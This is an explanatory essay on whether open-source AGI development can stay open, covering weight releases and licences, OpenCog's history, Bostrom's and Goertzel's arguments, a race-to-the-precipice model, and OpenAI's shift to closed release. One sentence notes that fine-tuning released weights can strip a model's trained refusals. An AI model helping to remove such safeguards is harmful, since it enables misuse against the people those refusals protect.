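# Whether open-source development of AGI can be kept open under commercial and government pressure

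## What it means to keep AI development open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary. Since 2008 a number of projects and companies have promised to develop AGI, or the advanced AI that might lead to it, in public, by publishing their research, code or trained systems for anyone to study and use. Some kept this promise for a while and then withdrew all or part of it. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 with a pledge of openness but had stopped publishing the details of its strongest models by 2023. Others still publish. Whether such development can stay open under commercial and government pressure depends partly on what "open" covers, and developers, lawyers and regulators use the word to mean different things.

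### What a developer can publish

A modern AI model is, roughly, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the formula, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing. But anyone who has the weights file, a program to run it and powerful enough computers can use the model.

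A developer can publish the weights and keep everything else private, or the reverse. A research paper gives outsiders the ideas, which a competent team can try to reproduce at its own expense. Training code saves that team months of engineering and shows what the developer actually did, but someone must still pay for a training run to produce a model. The training data lets outsiders check what a model learned from. The recipe (which data in which order, with which settings) lets them repeat the process or change a step partway through.

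Weights are the only item that outsiders can use immediately. They can run the model on their own machines without asking permission or sending their documents to another company. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training and is widespread. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals, which is one reason people dispute whether releasing weights is safe.

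A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed provider, and outsiders send it questions and get answers. Even so, a competitor can collect the answers and train a second model on them, a technique called distillation. The copy is imperfect, but it saves the competitor part of the work.

AI models can be open to different degrees. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) describes a scale that runs from paid access over the internet, through downloadable weights, to public weights, code and data with no restrictions on use. It also notes that the law has not settled where on this scale "open source" begins. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties but does not extend the exemption to products that make money. Singapore's framework for generative AI calls for everything an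 outsider would need to retrain the model from scratch. A bill in the United States mentions open-source models as possibly exempt but does not define them.

### Open source and open weights

The most careful attempt at a definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires that anyone be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

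That last requirement deliberately doesn't oblige developers to release all their data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* bases the duty on what the law allows. Developers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on. They must say where to get data that is publicly viewable or for sale. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The organisation argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

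Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) record criticism of this compromise from both sides. The Free Software Foundation would call an application that relies on private medical data nonfree, though perhaps ethically excusable. Others find the definition too strict, because people have made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama models without seeing the training code. That is a fair point about modifying an existing model, but it applies much less to building the next one, because finished weights don't include instructions for making a better model.

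Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is an example of a model at the open-source end. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what Ai2 released: the finished models, with 7 and 32 billion weights; snapshots from every stage of training; the exact training text, plus the larger pool of 9 trillion word fragments from which Ai2 selected it; the code for preparing data, training and testing; and the training logs. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use and resell the work. When the Open Source Initiative's volunteers tried out their definition, an earlier Olmo was among the few models that passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed.

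Ai2 justifies this work by arguing that many changes have to be made during development and cannot be added at the end. *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement, also says that users can trace the model's reasoning back to the data behind it. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of a common test of training methods, in which researchers reward a model for correct answers and watch its score rise. If the test questions were already in the model's training data, meaningless rewards can raise the score just as well, and outsiders cannot check the training data of an ordinary open-weight model.

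Devstral 2, a programming model with 123 billion weights from the French company Mistral AI, is open in a narrower sense. Mistral AI describes it as "open-weight". Anyone can download the finished weights, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Devstral 2* entry records no information about the training data. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds a clause to the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, that denies all rights to the model to any company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month. The programmer Simon Willison noted on the day of release in December 2025 that the restriction also applies to every derivative, whoever makes it. VentureBeat reported that companies above the revenue limit need a separate commercial licence even for internal use.

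Devstral 2 therefore falls short of the 2024 definition because data and code are missing and because not everyone can use the model without asking permission. The second failing hardly matters to a small company or a student, who can run the model, alter it and sell what they make. Devstral 2 is more typical than Olmo 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for.

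### Why past and future releases differ

A licence like Mistral's may be less binding than its wording suggests. A licence is a permission, and it has force where the licensor could otherwise forbid the use. Copyright provides that power for software. A model, however, combines code, data, documents and weights, and PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* describes how copyright, database rights and trade secrets overlap in covering them and vary by country. Whether anyone can hold copyright in weights is an open legal question. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on it and asks developers to state explicitly that the weights are free to all. If courts decided that weights can't be copyrighted, a revenue clause would have to rest on contract or some other right, but few large companies will want to test this in court.

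Any obligations in a licence fall on the people who receive the model. Mistral's licence covers "the weights of this model" and accompanying files, and it contains no promise about a successor. Permissive licences generally work this way. Stricter licences oblige anyone who modifies a work to share the result on the same terms, but a developer who owns all the rights can still release its own next version on any terms it likes. A duty to keep publishing would have to come from elsewhere, such as a founding charter, a contract with a funder, or a law.

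A developer can stop releasing open models at any time, but it can't recall the weights that people have already downloaded. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it put the weights on four download sites, and seven other companies offered access to the model over the internet the same day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two Apple desktop computers are enough to run it. If Meta deleted its own copy, the model would still be on other people's disks.

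Haese and Peukert recount an earlier case from software. In 2021 the company behind Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine, changed its licence, and other developers responded by building alternative versions. They also see benefits in corporate sponsorship. Across 13,740 open-source AI projects, contributions from outsiders rose after a new company joined and stayed higher over the following year. The danger is depending on a single sponsor whose incentives may shift.

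The comparison with software is imperfect, though, because replacing a model requires expensive training. Programmers can improve an abandoned search engine by writing more code, whereas people who take over an abandoned model can fine-tune it but will eventually need to train a new one from scratch on a cluster of specialised chips. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 of these chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding earlier experiments, and the model was never meant to rival the largest systems. Publishing the code, data and training recipe makes it possible to build a successor without the original developer, but someone still has to pay for the training.

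### Three meanings of "kept open"

"Kept open" can mean at least three things: that old releases stay available (availability), that new releases keep coming (continuity), and that new releases stay close to the frontier, the most capable models at the time (proximity).

A hypothetical laboratory, Heron, publishes the weights of Heron 1 in 2024, when it is one of the best models in the world, and lets anyone use, change and resell it. Two years later, Heron's investors want a return, and it offers the much stronger Heron 2 only as a paid service. Heron 1 is still on thousands of disks, and hobbyists still fine-tune it. Heron passes the test of availability because it has never withdrawn a release. It fails on continuity because it released no open model after Heron 1, and on proximity because its only open model is now two years behind.

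Once released, weights stay available almost automatically because copies exist. Training data is less secure, since a developer who lists web addresses cannot stop those pages from disappearing. Continuity depends on the developer deciding to release the weights of each new model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 and would not say whether the weights would follow.

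A developer can also keep releasing open models that are not close to the most capable ones. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five new models on 30 November 2026 with data, code and 1,707 intermediate snapshots, which is about as open as a release can be. The largest has 2.7 billion weights, and Ai2 made the models for researchers with modest computers. Meta has released a strong model with open weights but kept a stronger one, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

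Proximity is probably the hardest of the three to sustain, and Qiu and colleagues offer an economic reason. In their model a developer has a system of performance α₀ and chooses an openness ω between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). A second firm fine-tunes the system to performance α₁, which also stands for the revenue it brings in. Without regulation, the developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))·α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)·α₁

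where ε is the reputation it gains from openness, δ its share of the revenue when it sells access, and c the cost of running the system. The middle term, α₀ω, is the cost of documenting and releasing the system safely, which grows with its power.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.5 and c is 0.1. If the system is fully open, the second firm's best choice is to add 0.45 to its performance, and the developer's payoff is 0.225 − 0.5α₀. As openness approaches zero, fine-tuning disappears and the payoff approaches 0.4α₀. A weak system (α₀ = 0.1) therefore earns its developer 0.175 if open and 0.04 if closed, while a strong one (α₀ = 1) loses 0.275 if open and earns 0.4 if closed. The developer's incentive to keep the system closed grows with the system's performance. This result assumes that the developer gains only reputation from openness. A company that makes its money on other products that benefit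 from cheap AI would have different payoffs.

So far the gap between open and closed models has stayed small. Mozilla, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts open models about four months behind closed ones on average, and the Hugging Face report that 凤凰网 covered gives two to five months on some benchmarks. Both figures exclude models that laboratories have built but not released. They also describe the field as a whole, and open models can stay near the frontier even if one developer after another stops releasing them, as long as others take over.

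Several pressures push developers to stop releasing their models openly. Training is expensive, and a developer who gives the weights away loses the simplest way to earn the money back. Competitors copy models through distillation and other means, and OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington for help against this, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Funders who were patient at first come to want returns. Developers also fear that someone will use their model to do serious harm, which is why Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. Governments may also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

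## The first open AGI projects, from 2008

OpenCog, which released its first code in January 2008, was among the earliest attempts to build AGI as open-source software. The code began as a proprietary program at Novamente, a company run by OpenCog's leader, the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bill Hibbard also argued for openness in 2008, in a paper on open-source AI that he presented at the first conference on AGI. Goertzel lists the paper on his website beside a petition for transparent AI.

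OpenCog consists of several programs written by programmers, rather than one large formula whose weights come from training. The programs share a store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a network in which each item stands for a concept, a statement or a relation and can carry a value, such as how probable the statement is. One program draws conclusions from the statements and calculates how far to trust each conclusion. Another evolves short programs by trying variants and keeping those that do a task better. A third selects which parts of the network to work on, because a program that followed every possible inference would never finish. Goertzel expected human-level intelligence to emerge from these parts working together.

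In 2011 the immediate aim was to create a character in a game world modelled on Minecraft. The character was supposed to watch somebody build steps to reach a high object, and later build steps itself to reach a battery. If there were no blocks, it was supposed to look for another way up. The software recorded events in the game as logical statements, searched them for recurring patterns, such as "Bob often hits me", and planned actions using probabilities. In its interim report, the OpenCog Hong Kong Project (2011) aimed to hold a demonstration in August but warned that it might take a month or two longer.

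People had written most of OpenCog by hand, so publishing its code gave outsiders nearly everything they needed to continue the work. Its licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, also requires anyone who alters the code and runs it as an online service to offer users the altered source. A company could therefore build on OpenCog, but could not sell access to an improved version while keeping the improvements secret.

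### Who paid for it

Novamente shared the start-up costs with the Singularity Institute for AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group concerned with the dangers of AGI. The institute soon dropped out. Goertzel recalls in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that the relationship faded after a change of leadership, and that the institute then decided OpenCog was outside its focus. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) adds that the institute had come to prefer closed approaches.

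Many people around the institute believed that an AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel observed that anyone who fully accepted this should neither build AGI nor publish papers on how to build it. When he blogged about his work in 2010, commenters told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. The project faced pressure over safety in its first three years, which may have contributed to its loss of a funder, but the objectors had no power over the code.

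The Hong Kong government became a larger backer, covering 90 percent of the game-world project, a collaboration with Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Novamente owed the remaining 10 percent, about $40,000. The foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, paid the first half of Novamente's share through the non-profit Humanity+. According to a South China Morning Post investigation, relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants*, Epstein provided at least $113,000 between 2010 and 2015, which let Novamente act as the industry sponsor that the government's fund required. Three projects received HK$8.9 million (about $1.14 million) on this basis. The Post found no evidence tying Goertzel to Epstein's crimes. Goertzel denies having known of them and regrets the association.

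The Hong Kong fund paid for applied work. The 2011 project was to deliver an open-source toolkit that others could extend. A grant for 2013 and 2014 paid six programmers to work towards toy robots that could learn, communicate and form emotional bonds, according to Goertzel's description in the LittleSis database. The robot maker Hanson Robotics contributed two humanoid robots, according to another LittleSis entry.

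None of this required secrecy, and the sums were small. *Ben Goertzel on Charity* records that when the blogger Alexander Kruel asked Goertzel which charity should get a hypothetical $100,000, Goertzel named OpenCog and said it could make great use of the money. The three Hong Kong grants together came to less than half of what Ai2 later spent training Olmo 3's larger model.

### Tokens and Hyperon

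In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay in a digital token. SingularityNET sold tokens to the public that December and raised about $36 million, far more than OpenCog had ever received. The buyers got no rights over OpenCog's code. They stood to gain if demand for the token rose, and giving away software that attracts developers to the marketplace is compatible with that.

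In 2024 SingularityNET agreed with two other blockchain companies, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to merge their tokens as the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025. The alliance tied SingularityNET's finances to the price of a shared token. This is a kind of commercial pressure, but it affects research funding more than whether the results are public.

Some of the money goes to OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of the system around a new programming language. SingularityNET has offered outside developers more than $1 million in grants across 13 Hyperon challenges, each lasting three to nine months, according to a press release on RoboticsTomorrow. The older AtomSpace code is still public in 2026, and so is Hyperon. Neither has produced a system that competes with the leading language models.

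OpenCog therefore passes the tests of availability and continuity but not proximity. Goertzel's principles partly explain why it stayed open, since he kept publishing while a funder withdrew and strangers accused him of endangering everyone. But those principles never faced a serious commercial test. As far as the public record shows, nobody offered a large sum for exclusive rights to OpenCog, and no government asked Goertzel to withhold it. OpenCog is also a weak system, and in the economic model of Qiu and colleagues, a weak system earns its developer more if it is open.

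VentureBeat reported in 2017 that more than fifty companies used OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco. According to LittleSis, Hanson Robotics also tried it in its robot Sophia as a meditation assistant. These users already had the code for free and had little reason to want it closed. Keeping OpenCog open never required a large sacrifice, so we can't tell from its history whether Goertzel would have made one.

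### Goertzel and Pitt's case for openness

Goertzel and Pitt worked together on OpenCog, where Joel Pitt led the Hong Kong team. They say that their preference for open development is intuitive and that they can't prove it. Their argument has several premises, some of which hold up better today than others.

They begin by saying that no one can guarantee a friendly AGI, meaning one that acts for human benefit. A proof would need a precise definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have failed to supply, and probably a formal description of the physical world. If a small team had such a proof, there would be a case for leaving AGI to them. Without one, developers can only improve the odds of friendliness, and the question is whether working in public or in private improves them more.

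Goertzel and Pitt then argue that governments won't stop AGI. Before some dramatic breakthrough, nobody can draw a legal line between dangerous general AI and the useful narrow AI in search engines and trading systems. After the breakthrough, the benefits will be too obvious to give up, and countries that stay out of a ban will gain an advantage over those that join. A ban that some countries secretly break could be worse than none, since development would move to the governments that care least about ethics. This argument is against a total ban, and it doesn't rule out restrictions on what a company publishes, which are much easier to impose.

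Goertzel and Pitt also argue that closed projects are not reliably safe from bad people, because somebody may subvert the leadership, take the work by force, or defect with it to a rival. They distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". I think the point about theft is sound, but a secret that might leak is still harder to get than a file on a public website.

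They also expect openness to improve the software. They cite Linus's law, a saying among open-source programmers that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Outsiders can find mistakes in published code, and theorists can criticise the design behind it. Such scrutiny suits OpenCog, which stores much of its knowledge as explicit statements, better than it suits modern models, whose weights are unreadable. Outsiders who have those weights can still run experiments that a closed developer might not allow.

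The most important premise concerns misuse. Goertzel and Pitt concede that terrorists could turn an open AGI project into something terrible. They reply that knowledge about many dangerous technologies is already public and terrorists make little use of it, apparently because the people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working systems. They admit that nobody can measure how much protection this gives. The protection also depends on the release being hard to use. Research papers and half-finished code take skill to use, whereas anyone can run finished weights on their own machine, and later disputes about misuse are largely about that difference. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he worried much more about "nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs" than about a sudden runaway machine, even though he publishes early-stage AGI code himself.

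Goertzel and Pitt want work on AGI to start early. They argue that the same design will advance more slowly on today's computers than on the faster ones available in ten years, so an early start leaves more time to study each stage and develop an ethics to go with it. They also want the public to take part, for instance by teaching AGIs in online games and debating which goals the machines should have. A closed developer could do much of this too, by letting the public talk to a system whose code it keeps secret.

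### Bostrom on the short and the long term

Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers were divided over openness, and many feared leaving AGI to a few people. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that fear seriously but finds that whether openness is desirable depends on the period considered.

In the short term, publishing existing code lets more people use it at almost no cost, which Bostrom counts as a gain. Over a somewhat longer period, companies that can't profit from their discoveries may invest less in research, so requiring everyone to be open could slow progress, though it could also speed it up. A single laboratory that chooses openness probably speeds progress up a little. Bostrom expects faster progress to do more good than harm at this stage.

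Two further problems arise in the long term, as developers approach machines more intelligent than people. Developers must make the machines do what they intend, and whoever controls the machines must be brought to use them for the common good. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders will have smaller leads. Suppose a team needs six months to test its controls after the rest of the system is finished. A team with a two-year lead can take that time and stay ahead, but a team with a two-month lead may lose to someone less careful. The same applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

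Openness makes it less likely that one small group captures all the benefits of AGI, which was one reason Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. But it doesn't necessarily spread power evenly. Bostrom points out that computing power matters more once the algorithms are public, and governments and rich companies have most of it. If the last obstacle is a single clever idea rather than computing power, a small group could combine that idea with the public work and build AGI first.

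Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AGIs would restrain any member that went wrong, but admitted that this would fail if one AGI suddenly became far more capable than the others. Bostrom adds that AGIs built from the same public code may all share the same flaw. But he thinks outsiders could help more with safety than with performance, because a team can fool itself more easily about whether its system is safe than about whether it works.

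His verdict also depends on how much weight future generations get. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now has reason to want AGI sooner and its benefits widely shared, and openness may help with both. But those who weigh future generations equally will worry more about any increase in extinction risk.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put the worry about close races into a small mathematical model. It has four main quantities:

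- n is the number of teams racing to build the first AGI.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AGI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the other teams' choices.

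In the first case, two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1, μ = 2) don't know any capabilities, even their own, and each has an even chance of winning. If a team at full safety cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, but it also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team benefits from cutting precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

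If each team knows its own capability c but not its rival's, the formula gives a safety level of s = c/2. Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If the leader and the follower both know everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead. The follower can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than that lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can hold its position by choosing s = 0.3, since the follower would have to go below zero to beat it. If the leader took more precautions than that, the follower could overtake it by taking fewer. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, about 42 percent.

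A leader that knows a rival is close behind chooses less safety. With capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, the leader chooses safety of 0.7 if it knows only its own capability, but 0.3 if it knows both. If the follower's capability were 0.2, a fully informed leader could choose complete safety and still stay ahead. With these numbers, close races are common enough that knowledge raises the overall risk.

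The formulas give quite different risks when the other quantities change:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if all are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

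In the last row, the race is safer when teams know about their rivals than when they know only about themselves. The safest column applies only if teams don't know their own abilities, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the truth in 2013. That is much less true of companies that constantly test their models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. In those columns, the effect of knowledge depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

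The model also concerns knowledge of capabilities, but publishing code does more than reveal capabilities. It probably brings in more teams and narrows the differences between them, both of which raise the risk in most of these cases. It may also build trust and so reduce enmity, which lowers the risk. The model can't show which effect is larger.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. If customers won't buy an unreliable system, a team that skimps on precautions may fall behind. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these could prevent a race to the bottom. They warn that secrecy makes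 such agreements harder to reach.

### What to publish, and when

Bostrom treats different kinds of openness separately. He thinks developers should share safety methods and information about risks, provided this doesn't give away too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.

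Openness about capabilities gives society time to prepare, but it may intensify the race to build AGI. It also shows a government when and where to step in if it wants to take over a leading project. Publishing science and code makes such a takeover harder, because the work spreads across many countries and leaves less for any one government to seize.

If advanced AGI is far off, any science or code a laboratory publishes today will have spread anyway by the time the race gets close, so early openness has little downside. A laboratory could publish at first and stop later, but Bostrom points out that a policy it can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share AGI, and one of the main reasons to favour openness is the hope that nobody will monopolise AGI. When he wrote this, OpenAI was still new and openness was part of its brand.

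## How OpenAI went from open to closed, 2015–2023

OpenAI never made a binding promise to publish its models. In its launch statement of 11 December 2015, it described itself as a non-profit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to earn a return (OpenAI, 2015). It would share any patents with the world, and its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code. This left the decision to publish with the researchers and OpenAI, and the statement did not commit OpenAI to releasing trained models.

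The founders said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduce this wording. On OpenAI's website the phrase now ends at "as possible". The omission of "safely" is curious, because the word supports the company's later claim that openness always had limits.

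The founders had discussed those limits in private. In June 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that they would have an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring board consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Musk also wrote, three days before the launch, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." OpenAI was competing for recruits with Google's better-funded laboratory, DeepMind.

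The statement also said that funders had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted a bigger number so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had actually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

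### The "less open" email

In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous and sent him a blog post making the case. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

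Sutskever argued for closing later on safety grounds, and added in brackets that the reason to share everything in the meantime was recruitment. This would probably have mattered to a researcher who took a pay cut to join an open laboratory in 2016.

OpenAI prepared a milder version for the public. When a fact checker at Wired asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the draft. OpenAI made its most exact promise about openness on an early version of its website, where it said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, but would not "keep information private for private benefit".

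### Billions of dollars

Commercial pressure was weak at first. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing power for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition.

By mid-2017 OpenAI needed much more computing power, and Sutskever explained why in his updates to Musk. A large cluster had once let a rich laboratory run more experiments at the same time, he wrote, but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up. Engineers had since learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips, and the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Ten billion dollars is more than seventy times what the non-profit raised from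 all its donors.

Fear of foreign governments also came up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans for AI and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched a path in which OpenAI would go from non-profit to for-profit in 2018, and then become a "government project" at some unknown date. As far as the published emails show, no government had asked OpenAI for anything.

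The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk broke off the talks and told them to leave or carry on as a non-profit. He later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. That December he told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

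OpenAI chose which of these messages to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours its side, but the messages are still good evidence that both sides thought a non-profit could not raise enough money. The founders argued about money and control, and hardly mentioned publication. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should keep other laboratories "honest and open via leading by example", but in the same email he wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". This fell short of the launch statement's strong encouragement to publish, but did not flatly contradict it, because the statement had also counted blog posts and code as publishing.

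### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter of its guiding principles. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that it would share more of its research on safety, policy and standards instead. Altman had sent Musk a draft, and Musk had replied, "Sounds fine".

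OpenAI announced in its Charter, five years before GPT-4, that it would publish less. It gave only safety and security as reasons. Its founders had spent much of the previous year discussing how to raise billions of dollars, but the Charter does not connect its stated need for "substantial resources" to publishing. OpenAI also did not say how dangerous a system would have to be before it stopped publishing, or who would decide.

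In another clause, OpenAI wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. If that is right, anything that preserves OpenAI's lead, including secrecy, arguably serves its mission.

### What the staged release of GPT-2 found

OpenAI put the publishing clause into practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the weights, training code and dataset because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many groups did so at first and give people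 time to discuss the risks.

The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct, but criticised OpenAI for the way it did so, and warned about hinting at dangers without backing them up. In May OpenAI adopted a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions and, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains, use the time between them to analyse risks and benefits. Outside partners studied the bigger versions before the public got them. Researchers at Cornell University, for instance, asked people how credible they found text from models of different sizes:

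| Release in 2019 | Weights | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step roughly doubled the model's size but added only 0.19 points. OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

Other findings were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a detector in actual use would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy.

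People could misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but found no code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, says OpenAI kept monitoring forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation. OpenAI found considerable discussion of misuse there after GPT-2's first release in spring 2019, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments after that. Discussion of misuse also rose and fell with media coverage, so OpenAI's own warnings may have attracted some of the interest. Professional analysts saw no change in the operations of highly skilled groups, though such groups rarely discuss their plans in public.

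Outsiders reproduced GPT-2 quickly and misuse still didn't follow, so it seems more likely that the model was never very useful to criminals than that delaying its release prevented some harm.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, did most of the work of rebuilding the largest version of GPT-2 in April and May 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that it took about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus free computing from Google. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released one later that month, which they describe in *OpenGPT-2*. The work took two master's students with no experience of language modelling and about $50,000 of cloud computing.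 They had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its data, but their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they reported.

The full-size model therefore stayed unavailable to the public for about six months. That gave the Cornell and Middlebury teams time to do some useful work, and the delay depended on several other groups voluntarily holding back. A later attempt at gradual release failed sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

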